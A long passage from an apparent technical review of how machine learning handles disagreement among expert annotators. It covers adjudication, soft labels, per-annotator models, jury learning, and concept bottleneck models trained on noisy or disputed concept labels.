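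A vote would produce the same labels in both cases, but the model also estimates high error rates for the smaller school. The developer might then dismiss skilled radiologists or give their labels less weight on other images. Walter and Irwig similarly argue that observers who rarely match the majority may be no less accurate than the others but may use different criteria.

Repeated dissent by the same annotators on the same cases is a warning sign in the labels. If the strict radiologists each missed 40% of enlarged hearts independently, both would miss 16% of them. In the example both miss 40%, because they always dissent together. A developer who sees this pattern should ask the annotators about their definitions, because the labels alone don't show whether the annotators share a definition or a mistake.

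Xu and Jurgens describe another extension, NUTMEG, which estimates reliability and labels separately for each demographic group. The same idea could apply to schools of radiologists, but only if the developer knows which school each radiologist belongs to. The developer would also end up with one label per school and no rule for choosing between them.

### Which disagreements discussion resolves

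Adjudication by discussion can reveal why annotators disagree. *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) examines sleep staging, in which experts assign each short segment of a sleep recording to one of five stages. Two independent experts agree on about 82.6% of segments. In the study, 36 experts adjudicated 4,543 cases. The experts' backgrounds, the quality and presentation of the data, and the guidelines all affected, in different ways, whether experts disagreed at first and whether discussion resolved the disagreement.

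The researchers had first watched three sleep technologists discuss disputed segments in person. Some disagreements ended without argument once the technologists changed the display settings, such as the scale of the brain waves. For other segments, they asked to see the recording just before or after. Resolving one segment sometimes resolved the next few as well. They mostly discussed the guidelines and whether particular patterns were present. A developer could prevent some of these disputes by giving everyone the same display and enough context from the start.

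Other disputes remain unresolved after discussion. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers discuss whether a text was sarcastic or whether it expressed a particular relation. In each group of three, one worker initially disagreed with the other two. After two rounds of discussion, the workers reconsidered their labels individually and could choose "irresolvable" instead of either label. Whether a group resolved a case depended on the task, the extent of the initial disagreement and the reasons for it, and the amount and quality of the discussion.

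These workers were not experts, but developers could use the same design with experts. An "irresolvable" option lets a panel report that it could not settle a dispute about definitions. The researchers also had several groups discuss the same case. If separate panels of experts reach the same label, the evidence probably settled the dispute, but if their labels differ, the result depended on who was on each panel.

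### When seniority decides

Experts may agree after a discussion out of deference. In the sleep technologists' in-person discussions, the most dominant member, or the one who seemed most expert, sometimes had an advantage, so the researchers hid experts' identities and backgrounds in the main study. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* notes similar concerns about vocal leaders and confirmation bias, but says earlier discussions of these problems lacked data.

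Some procedures explicitly let the more senior expert decide. The knee study in the first section used the more senior radiologist's reading for many disagreements between two readers. Under that rule, the final label always matches the senior reader's, whether or not the two agree. The junior reading shows which knees are disputed but cannot correct the senior reader's mistakes. Walter and Irwig note that treating a senior clinician as always right biases the estimated error rates of everyone else.

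For Sun, Cheng and colleagues' *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents using computers, three annotators independently judged whether the agent had completed its task in each of 1,128 recorded attempts, and wrote down their reasons. All three agreed on 75% of the attempts. Pairs of senior reviewers discussed the other 282 and gave a final verdict. The reviewers could use the annotators' reasons, so a junior annotator's observation could change the result.

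The researchers discarded 109 attempts because of quality problems. If these were all disputed cases, as the description of the procedure suggests, 39% of the disputes never received a label. The benchmark may therefore contain too few hard cases, and ProcessBench's discard rule creates the same risk. When the reviewers later checked 373 candidates for a harder test set, they found 18 wrong verdicts, so the earlier procedure had not removed all the mistakes.

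It is hard to measure whether adjudication produces better labels than voting. Schaekermann and colleagues' sleep-staging paper cites a study of retinal photographs in which group discussion found a larger share of the true cases than majority vote. Such comparisons are fair only if the truth comes from a source other than the panel, such as a later test. If researchers take the panel's verdict as the truth, the adjudicated labels will be correct by definition.

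### Rewriting the instructions

A clearer definition can prevent many disputes that adjudication would otherwise have to settle one at a time. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, hired expert annotators at $250 an hour to judge AI responses to questions about images. Three annotators judged whether each response was correct. They were unanimous 61% of the time in pilot rounds and 75% of the time after the researchers revised the instructions. Agreement about which of two responses was better rose from 63% to 75%.

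The main change was to tell annotators to focus on major, objective errors and to penalise serious omissions, such as when a caption for a detailed photograph says only that it shows a person. Before this, some annotators had been objecting to details that no one could verify from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil.

Part of the gain therefore came from changing what annotators were asked to judge. Under the new instructions, "correct" means free of major errors and omissions, so a model trained on these labels would learn little about minor mistakes. That may be what the developer wants, but it makes the labels incompatible with those from a benchmark such as Hard2Verify, whose annotators recorded every error. Yasunaga and colleagues also refined the instructions over several pilots, so practice may have contributed to the gain.

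The annotators still split on a quarter of the correctness judgements, and the researchers settled these by majority vote. For comparisons, they excluded responses on which all three annotators gave different answers or most saw no clear difference. Better instructions reduced the need for a rule to settle disagreements but did not remove it. Agreement on medical privacy also remained low in Ke and colleagues' tasks after a pilot and revised guidelines.

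### Replacing the vote with a computer check

For some reasoning steps, a developer can avoid human votes. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved. Everyone who checks the same proof gets the same result, so there are no conflicting labels to merge.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for a panel of experts to label. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann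 Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed the result by computer (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). People still have to confirm that a formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but they only need to read the statement and its definitions, not the whole proof.

A proof checker also settles disputes about rigour by enforcing a strict standard. In the earlier fraction example, the usual Lean rule for multiplying through by $3x - 7$ requires a proof that $3x - 7$ is not zero, so the stricter marker's judgement would stand.

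Most solutions from language models are in ordinary language, however, and someone has to translate them into Lean. If the check then fails, the error may be in the translation rather than in the original step. A successful check shows that a step is valid but not that it helps to solve the problem, so experts could still disagree about whether to label it "neutral". Computer code allows a weaker kind of check. A developer can run a program on a set of tests, but passing them shows only that the program works in the cases they cover.

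Few concepts outside mathematics and code have definitions that a computer could check. Software could measure the width of the heart relative to the chest in an X-ray and get the same number every time. But someone would still have to choose the cutoff above which a heart counts as enlarged.

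## Training models to predict the spread of judgements

A developer can also leave the cutoff for an enlarged heart undecided, keep every radiologist's label, and train a model to predict how radiologists would divide over a new X-ray. In the earlier example, the radiologists split three to two on hearts that only the broad definition covers. The model should predict that about 60% of the radiologists would call these hearts enlarged, and ideally which radiologists would do so.

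### Shares as training targets

The simplest method gives each item a soft label, in this case the share of annotators who chose each category. The model takes the item as input and outputs a probability for each category. The loss is the cross-entropy from the first section, with the share in place of a 0 or 1. If seven of ten experts say "yes" and the model gives "yes" a probability of $q$, the loss is

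$$L(q) = -0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$$

The slope of the loss $L(q)$ is $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, which equals zero only at $q = 0.7$. The loss is lowest there, at 0.61, compared with 0.69 at $q = 0.5$ and 1.39 at $q = 0.99$. With the majority vote as a hard label, the loss would be $-\log q$ and training would push $q$ towards 1. Training on the ten labels one at a time has the same effect as training on the share, because the average of the ten losses is $L(q)$.

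The share of "yes" answers from two or three experts is a very imprecise estimate of the share among all qualified experts. Suppose 70% of qualified experts would say "yes" to an item. Two experts can only produce a share of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the typical error (the standard deviation) is 0.32. With three experts, the typical error is 0.26, and all three give the same answer 37% of the time, which makes the item look undisputed. With 20 experts, the typical error falls to 0.10.

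Imprecise shares can still train a good model if the data contain many similar items, because the errors tend to cancel out. They are a bigger problem for unusual items, and for anyone who wants to check the model's prediction on a single item. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) started from about 1,000 crowd labels per example and found that shares from 15 or 20 random workers were close to those of the full crowd. Few medical datasets have even 15 expert labels per image. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) describes a way to find how many annotators a particular task needs. The researchers trained models on labels from random subsets of 3 to 100 annotators and measured how much of the full improvement over majority-vote labels each subset gave.

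### A share of experts or one expert's confidence

A soft label of 0.3 can mean that 30% of experts say "yes", or that each expert is 30% sure. Suppose ten dermatologists judge whether a mole has an irregular border. Three are certain that it does and seven are certain that it does not, because they define "irregular" differently. They then see a blurred photograph of a second mole, and each thinks there is a 30% chance that its border is irregular. Their average confidence is 0.3 for both moles, but if they had to give hard labels, three would say "yes" to the first mole and none would say "yes" to the second.

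The first case needs an agreed definition, while a sharper photograph might settle the second. A model trained on average confidence would output 0.3 for both, so an overseer couldn't tell which remedy to try. Recording each expert's probability, not just the average, distinguishes the two cases.

Asking annotators how confident they are can reduce the number needed, which helps when experts are scarce. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) found that training an image classifier on probabilities from a few people could bring much the same benefits as training it on hard labels from many more. But *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) cautions that people often find it difficult to assign accurate probabilities, so a developer may still need several annotators per item.

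### A model of each annotator

A share does not record who gave which label. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept this information by giving their model a separate output for each annotator. A shared network processes the text, and a small extra layer for each annotator predicts that person's label. The loss adds up the errors over every pair of an item and an annotator who labeled it:

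$$L = \sum_i \sum_{j \in A_i} \ell\big(y_{ij},\, p_j(x_i)\big)$$

Here $A_i$ is the set of annotators who labeled item $i$, $y_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s label, $p_j(x_i)$ is the model's prediction of that label, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy. Annotators who skipped an item add nothing to its loss. For the hearts on which the radiologists disagree, this model can learn to predict "yes" for the three with the broad definition and "no" for the other two, which brings the loss close to zero. A model with a single output minimizes its loss by predicting a 0.6 probability of "yes", which still leaves a loss of about 0.67 per label.

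Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested the method on 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators had labeled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. They compared a model trained on majority votes with one that predicted all 18 annotators' labels and then combined them by vote. They scored each model's predictions of the majority label by F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that were hateful with the share of hateful posts that were flagged. The per-annotator model scored 59.5 out of 100 and the majority-vote model 57.3. Eighteen separate models, one per annotator, scored only 53.5, probably because some annotators had labeled too few posts.

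The per-annotator model showed no clear gain on a dataset of Reddit posts labeled for emotion by 82 annotators. It did better on two emotions and worse on four, and the ranges of scores largely overlapped. When the data was limited to the 53 annotators who had each labeled more than 1,000 posts, the model did better on four of the six emotions, but the ranges still overlapped.

The method had a clearer advantage at finding disputed posts. The real annotators tended to disagree more on posts where the predictions for the 18 annotators varied more, and this variation correlated with disagreement more strongly than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did. But a simpler model that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47. A developer who only wants to flag disputed items may therefore not need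 to model individual annotators.

A separate layer for each annotator becomes expensive when there are thousands of them. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, instead represent each annotator by an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns during training. The model takes a text and an annotator's embedding as input and outputs that annotator's predicted label. Training maximises

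$$\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, a_i)$$

where each $i$ is now one pair of a text $x_i$ and an annotator $a_i$. This is the per-annotator loss again with the sign reversed. On the emotion data, accuracy at predicting individual labels rose from about 63% to between 68% and 70%, depending on the underlying language model. Deng and colleagues report gains of 4% to 17% on four datasets with more than 50 annotators.

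The model was tested on the same annotators who supplied its training labels. A radiologist who joins a project later has no embedding, so the developer would first need to collect some labels from them.

### Choosing whose judgements count

Even with a good model of every annotator, someone has to decide whose judgements to follow when they conflict. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), the user makes this choice explicit by describing a jury, for example six women and six men. The model predicts the toxicity score, from 0 to 4, that an annotator would give a comment, using the comment, the annotator's identity and the groups the annotator belongs to. It is trained to minimise the squared error between predicted and actual scores. To judge a new comment, the system fills the jury's seats at random with annotators who fit the description and averages their predicted scores.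 It does this for 100 juries and outputs the median of their averages.

Suppose the predicted scores average 1.6 in one group and 0.6 in another, and a comment counts as toxic if the jury's average is at least 1. A jury with four members from the first group and eight from the second averages 0.93, so the comment passes. Moving one seat from the second group to the first raises the average to 1.02, so the comment counts as toxic. The system can search for the smallest change that reverses a verdict, which shows a user how much the verdict depends on the choice of jury.

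Gordon and colleagues trained the model on 107,620 comments, each with scores from five of 17,280 annotators. Its predictions of individual scores were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a model that predicted a single score for each comment. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modelling individuals. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

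Sixteen online moderators then designed juries, which changed an average of 13.6% of the verdicts. The changes tended to affect comments that annotators disagreed about. The correct verdict depends on whose opinion should count, so the changes were not necessarily improvements. Gordon and colleagues warn that a user could choose a biased jury, deliberately or not, and that a platform could use the jury to avoid blame for its decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition.

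They also suggest medical uses, such as giving more weight to doctors with a particular background, but leave these to future work. A hospital could fill every seat with radiologists who use the strict definition of an enlarged heart. This would make its choice of definition visible, whereas a vote would leave it hidden.

### Scoring a predicted split

Accuracy on the majority label measures how often a model picks the most common answer. A distance measures how far the predicted split of answers is from the observed one. The two scores can rank models in opposite orders, as in this example with three images.

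| | Experts who say "yes" | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 60% | 100% | 45% |
| Image 2 | 60% | 100% | 45% |
| Image 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority label correct | | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Average gap | | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Model A is better for a developer who needs one answer per image. But it gives no sign that experts disagree about any image, so Model B is better for an overseer who wants to know which images need a second opinion.

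The choice of distance matters too. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) describes a competition for models that learn from disagreement. The organisers had used cross-entropy in earlier years but dropped it because it can behave counterintuitively. For instance, a perfect prediction scores 0.61 on a 7-to-3 split and 0 on a unanimous item. They replaced it with the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between predicted and actual proportions across all categories. For graded scales they used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far the probability has to move. If every expert gives a knee a grade of 1, a model that predicts grade 2 has a Wasserstein distance of 1, while a model that predicts grade 4 has a distance of 3. The Manhattan distance is 2 in both cases.

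When few people label each item, a model can score better on Manhattan distance by ignoring a small minority. Suppose 90% of experts would say "yes", and three of them label the item. A model that correctly predicts 90% will miss the observed share by 0.15 on average, while a model that predicts 100% will miss it by only 0.10. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because its expected value is lowest when the model predicts the true share, however few annotators there are.

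### The 2025 competition

Fifteen teams submitted predictions for four sets of texts, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. They could predict the spread of labels, each annotator's own label, or both. The winning system, Opt-ICL, used a language model already trained on more than 40 datasets in which annotators disagreed. To predict an annotator's label, it included as many of that person's earlier labels in the prompt as would fit.

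On the irony data, Opt-ICL's Manhattan distance was 0.422, compared with 0.518 for a baseline that predicted the same common split for every item. Since the distance counts the gap for both "ironic" and "not ironic", these scores correspond to average errors of 21 and 26 percentage points in the predicted share of "ironic" labels. Even a perfect model would have a sizeable error because the posts had only about five labels each. If 30% of people would call a reply ironic, the share among five random annotators would differ from 30% by 17 points on average.

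Predicting individuals' labels was harder. Opt-ICL got 28.9% of individual irony labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most common label. No other team did significantly better than this baseline on irony, and the baseline finished fifth overall in predicting individual labels.

The top three teams at predicting the spread all predicted each annotator's label first, then combined the predictions. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), the second-placed team's paper, reports that this approach gave competitive results. Annotators' earlier labels improved Opt-ICL's predictions a lot, but their age or gender barely helped.

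Some results on the two smallest datasets look much stronger. One system got 12.4% of individual labels wrong on the sentence task, compared with 34.5% for the baseline. But the leading systems on these datasets also used the annotators' written explanations. If a system's input includes the explanation for the item it has to predict, that explanation may reveal the label.

The competition did not test any system on new annotators. *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) compared five annotator-aware models on the four datasets and found that which one did best depended on the metric.

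### Language models as predictors of disagreement

A developer without several human labels per item could ask a language model to estimate how people's labels would vary. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot responses. They compared reasoning models, which were trained on problems with checkable answers, with chat models trained on human feedback. The chat models answered either directly or after a short chain of reasoning. The models had between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters.

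Asking a model what percentage of people would say "yes" predicted the human split much better than asking ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. The direct question came closer to the human split in 92.5% of comparisons on randomly chosen items. Counting answers was usually better at predicting the majority label, so the two methods, like the models in the table, rank differently on the two scores.

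On items where people were closely divided, the reasoning models beat the chat models in only 18% of comparisons. Chat models did better with a short chain of reasoning than without one in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with a single right answer makes models less able to represent several defensible ones. In a small sample of outputs, the reasoning models usually assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, which similarly found that long reasoning mostly determined the final answer and did little to improve the predicted shares.

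The test on divided items does not show whether models can tell divided items from clear ones, because a model can score well by predicting a split everywhere. Ni and colleagues selected items on which between a third and a half of annotators were in the minority, so a model that always answered "50%" would miss these shares by at most 0.17. The language models did worse than this constant guess, with average errors ranging from 0.19 to 0.29 over all sizes.

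The correlation between predicted and actual disagreement on random items is a better test of that ability. For chatbot preferences, a small model that Ni and colleagues trained on human labels had the lowest error on divided items, 0.09, but a correlation of 0.003 on random ones. The best language model's correlation was 0.23. For hate speech, another small model trained on human labels reached a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best language model. The language models date from around the start of 2025, so current ones may do better.

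### Mistakes among the minority views

Critics object that these methods preserve mistakes along with legitimate views. If all experts consider a step valid but each mislabels 10% of steps, on average only 90% of them will label it valid, and the model will predict disagreement that does not exist. Deng and colleagues concede that it is not easy to tell whether an annotator gave a label by mistake or for subjective reasons.

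*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such mistakes are. For each of 500 pairs of sentences, four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and had to explain each choice. At least a month later, they reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them.

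For 188 of the 500 pairs (37.6%), at least one label lost the support of everyone who had chosen it. In one case, all four annotators said that two sentences about Jesuits in Asia contradicted each other, but one also chose "follows". That annotator's explanation mentioned a speaker who does not understand, which has nothing to do with either sentence. Training a model on the original labels would have meant training it on this mistake.

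Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 for the original labels and 0.50 without the labels that annotators had assigned but later rejected themselves. The pairs still had an average of 1.5 different labels each, so much of the disagreement was not simple error. The mistake rate may be higher than usual, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose pairs that other annotators had already disagreed on. Some annotators may also have dropped a reasonable label after reading their colleagues' explanations.

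Alpha rose to 0.69 when labels were kept only if at least two of the other three annotators accepted them. But this rule resembles a vote and can remove a minority view that an annotator still defends. Self-review avoids this problem and suits experts, who can usually explain their labels.

An easier safeguard is to treat an item as disputed only if at least two annotators dissent, as Ni and colleagues did for their divided items. If five annotators would all agree but each independently makes a mistake 10% of the time, at least one will dissent on 41% of items, and two or more on only 8%. But an item will also not be treated as disputed when a lone expert dissents because they noticed something real.

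Per-annotator models also offer some protection against random mistakes. If a radiologist's slips are random, the answer the model rates most likely is still that radiologist's usual one. But the model will copy a consistent mistake, such as always missing faint fractures. *NUTMEG* (2025) found that estimating labels separately for each group before training reduced the effect of careless labels and improved models that learn from disagreement. However, a mistake shared by a group could still look like a difference of opinion.

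### From offensive language to expert labels

Most of these results concern hate speech, toxicity, emotions, irony and similar judgements about text. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists much the same tasks as typical and reports a kappa of just 0.27 for the emotion data. None of the experiments above used experts who labeled medical concepts or steps in a proof.

Experts can disagree just as much, as the low agreement on lung nodules and edema showed, but often for other reasons. People who judge offensive comments have lasting differences in values and experience, which a model can learn from their earlier labels. Two mathematicians may disagree because one overlooked an error, and an embedding would not predict who will overlook the next one. The methods look more promising when experts consistently use different definitions, such as different cutoffs for an enlarged heart.

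Expert labels are also scarce. The 186 HealthBench physicians gave an average of about 330 labels each, well below the 1,000 that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used as a minimum in their second emotion test. Embeddings may need fewer, since most annotators in the jury learning data had scored only 20 comments. ProcessBench and most of the knee concepts have only one label per item, so neither can be used to train a model of the spread. The lung nodule scans, with ratings from up to four radiologists, are a better starting point.

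The most direct evidence on experts is discouraging. Borgohain and Mariathas's classifier could not predict which HealthBench cases two physicians would disagree on. Some of that failure could come from chance in which physicians graded each case, and more labels on the same cases would help show how much.

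## Concept bottleneck models with disputed concept labels

A disputed concept label can affect a concept model twice. During training, it is a target for the concept predictor $g$ and, in some designs, an input to the answer predictor $f$. After training, a person may overwrite the model's prediction for the same concept with a value that another expert would reject.

### Flipped labels in training

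*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage from wrong concept labels. They used the CUB bird photographs and AwA2, a set of animal photographs with 85 labeled attributes, and flipped each yes-or-no concept label with a fixed probability. In their main experiments they trained $g$ and $f$ separately, so $f$ learned from the flipped labels rather than from $g$'s predictions. The table gives their results on CUB.

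| Concept labels flipped | Species correct | Concepts correct | Species correct after a person corrects every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 57.7% | 93.8% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 91.6% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 89.1% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 53.1% |

At 40% noise, the concept alignment score, which measures how closely a model's internal representations match the true concepts, fell from 84.3% to 58.4%. Flipping the species labels as well made little difference. Noise had less effect on AwA2, where accuracy fell from 86.5% to 77.1% at 30% noise and to 41.9% at 40%.

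The concept accuracy of 85.4% is not much higher than the 80% or so that a model would get by answering "absent" every time. Only about 20% of concept labels in CUB are positive, according to *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026).

Flips do some of the damage by compressing the model's predictions. With 40% noise, a feature that every bird of a species has is labeled "present" in about 60% of that species' photographs, and a feature that none of them has is labeled "present" in about 40%. The best predictions for $g$ are then 0.6 and 0.4, but $f$ has learned from ones and zeros. Park and colleagues also tried sequential training, which removes the mismatch by having $f$ learn from $g$'s predictions. This raised accuracy from 23.3% to 47.0% at 30% noise, but accuracy reached only 6.1% at 40% noise.

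The last column of the table shows the damage to $f$ itself. Even if a person corrected all 112 concepts, the model trained with 40% noise would classify species less accurately than a model trained on clean labels does without corrections.

Joint training, which fits both parts together, seems to avoid the collapse. At 40% noise, jointly trained models still predicted the right species 50.1% of the time. But their concept accuracy was 57.3%, below the 80% achievable by always predicting "absent". The concept outputs must have carried information about the species that had little to do with the named features.

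Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a similar split on synthetic images of coloured shapes. When they lowered $\lambda$, the weight on the concept loss, from 1 to 0.01, the models stayed almost perfect at the task, but their agreement with the true concepts fell to chance. Connecting one model's $g$ to another model's $f$ also reduced accuracy to chance, so each model encoded the answer in its own way. On CUB, with all the concept labels and $\lambda$ at 1, the same swap reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. This experiment varied the weight of the labels and not their quality, but flipped labels probably have a similar effect because they give $g$ less information about the concepts. An overseer looking only at species accuracy would pick the jointly trained model, although its reported concepts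 mean very little.

### A few concepts cause most of the loss

Flips were equally common for every concept, but accuracy fell much more for some concepts than for others. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average, and about 23% of the concepts were susceptible. At 40% noise, the models' accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the others. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the answer were all susceptible.

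Park and colleagues suggest that susceptible concepts may be more ambiguous. A simpler possibility is that they are mostly the features a species has, since the susceptible share is close to the share of positive labels. A model that defaults to "absent" when the labels are unreliable would get exactly those features wrong, and they are the ones that identify the bird. If so, the susceptible concepts in this experiment are not necessarily the ones experts would dispute.

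To protect these concepts during training, Park and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation. Ordinary training looks for weights $w$ with a low loss $L$. This method looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\varepsilon\| \le \rho} L(w + \varepsilon)$$

At each step, the algorithm estimates which change of size $\rho$ to the weights would raise the loss most, computes the gradient at the changed weights and uses it to update the original ones. Park and colleagues show that, in a simplified two-layer model, this acts as a penalty on large weights and activations, which limits how much the model fits wrong labels. Accuracy on CUB rose from 50.3% to 54.2% at 20% noise and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%. It rose slightly more with clean labels, from 74.3% to 79.0%, so the method seems to improve training in general more than it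 specifically corrects for wrong labels.

Their second remedy applies after training, when a person corrects the model's concept predictions. Identifying the susceptible concepts requires comparison with a model trained on clean labels, so Park and colleagues directed corrections to the concepts with predictions closest to 0.5. At 20% noise, correcting five of these raised accuracy from 50.3% to 71.2%, while correcting five random concepts raised it to 56.2%. Sharpness-aware training with ten corrections gave an accuracy of 85.1% at 20% noise but only 12.4% at 40% noise.

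The corrected values came from the original CUB labels, which serve as ground truth in the experiment. If experts dispute a concept, the model's predictions may be uncertain for the same images the experts disagree about. The method would then select the concept for correction on those images, even though there is no agreed value to enter.

### Treating the label as a preference

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the concept loss instead. Its method assumes only that the recorded label is better than the model's own guess. For each concept, it samples a value from the model's predicted probabilities. Training raises the probability of the recorded label if the sampled value differs from it, and otherwise changes nothing.

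Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the label pushes the model's score with strength $1-p$. Under the preference loss, it does so only when the drawn value differs from the label, which happens with probability $1-p$, so the average strength is $(1-p)^2$. When $p = 0.5$, a wrong label pushes the score with an average strength of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels therefore shift the gradient less, in absolute terms, under the preference loss than under cross-entropy.

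But the preference loss also weakens the push from correct labels. Suppose the model gives "present" a probability of 0.9. A correct "present" label pushes with a strength of 0.1 under cross-entropy and 0.01 under the preference loss, while a mistaken "absent" label pushes with a strength of 0.9 and 0.81. The mistaken label's push is therefore 9 times as strong as the correct label's under cross-entropy and 81 times as strong under the preference loss.

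This matters for disputed labels. If seven of ten experts say "present", cross-entropy is lowest at a prediction of 0.7. Under the preference loss, the two sides balance at the prediction $q$ for which

$$0.7\,(1-q)^2 = 0.3\,q^2$$

which gives about 0.60. (The calculation ignores any gradient that passes through the random draw.) The preference loss is therefore a poor choice for a developer who wants a concept's probability to match the share of experts.

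The preference loss raised a jointly trained model's species accuracy on the ordinary CUB labels from 75.3% to 80.0%. Penaloza and colleagues also flipped labels according to the annotators' own confidence ratings, from 10% of the most confident labels to 40% of the least confident. On these labels, the preference loss reached 79.3% accuracy and cross-entropy reached 73.3%.

### Random flips and expert disputes

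Park and colleagues list subjective disagreement as one source of the noise they simulate, but flipping labels at random differs from expert disagreement in ways that affect the result.

Suppose the irregularity of a mole's border is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of images. One dermatologist calls a border irregular above 0.4 and another above 0.6, so they disagree on 20% of the images. A developer randomly assigns each image to one of them to label. By either dermatologist's standard, 10% of the labels are wrong, the same share as if 10% of that dermatologist's own labels had been flipped at random. A model that learned from the two dermatologists' labels would predict irregularity with probability 0 below 0.4, 0.5 between the cutoffs and 1 above 0.6. A model that learned from one dermatologist's randomly flipped labels would predict 0.1 or 0.9 for every image. Unlike random flips,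 which affect all images equally, the disagreement affects only the borderline images, and the model's predictions show which ones those are.

Real labels look more like the first case. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators classified posts as hateful, offensive or neither and highlighted the words behind their choice. Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels for posts on the border between hateful and offensive, 73.1% had highlighted substantially the same words. These pairs had used much the same evidence but set different thresholds for calling a post hateful. Errors in concept labels also follow patterns. The CUB mismatches that Saralajew and colleagues found typically occur where a feature is not visible, and the missing redness labels in SkinCon depended on skin tone.

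Park and colleagues also tested other kinds of noise, such as flips within groups of related concepts and flips only where the species label was also wrong. Accuracy fell about as much with grouped flips as with independent ones. Penaloza and colleagues flipped labels according to annotator confidence, which comes closer to a dispute because doubtful labels change more often. But none of these schemes simulates an annotator who consistently applies their own definition of a concept.

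Another experiment by Park and colleagues hints that consistent concept definitions could help a model identify species even when its labels differ from human ones. They had ChatGPT label the CUB concepts once for each species. Its labels matched the human ones only 21.8% of the time by their measure, yet a model trained on them identified the right species 68.5% of the time, compared with 50.3% when 20% of labels were flipped at random. Because every bird of a species received the same labels, the model could still tell the species apart.

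A developer who hires one expert with unusual definitions may be in a similar position. The model's final accuracy would barely reveal the problem, but a colleague who read its concepts would misunderstand them. Random label flips are therefore a better model of careless mistakes than of disputes over definitions. They probably exaggerate how much such a dispute harms the final answer, and they don't capture the change in what the concept means.

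### Corrections from people who are unsure

People who correct a trained model's concept predictions may be unsure of their corrections. Collins and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to study this directly. They let people replace a predicted concept with a 0, a 1 or a probability in between.

They first simulated uncertainty in two datasets. In UMNIST, which they built from handwritten digits, the task is to add up the digits in an image, and the concepts are the digits' values. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the task is to predict from 13 other labels whether an X-ray has no findings. A parameter $\delta$ controlled how soft the concept values were, from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for values that give no information about the image.

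When models had trained on labels marked as fully certain, their accuracy after corrections dropped sharply as the corrections became more uncertain. Training on softer labels helped. On UMNIST, models trained with $\delta$ at 0.2 or 0.4 handled corrections at 0.4 to 0.6 better, even when the training and correction levels differed. Training labels that were too soft made the models worse, so a developer has to find a middle level.

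Real doubt is harder to enter into a model. CUB's annotators could mark a label as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", but nobody knows what probability they meant by "probably". Collins and colleagues tried several values and found that the choice could greatly change the accuracy after corrections. The markings also don't show which options the doubt covers. Someone labeling a beak may be certain that it is not rounded but unsure whether it is pointed or dagger-shaped. Spreading the doubt over every shape made the corrections much less useful.

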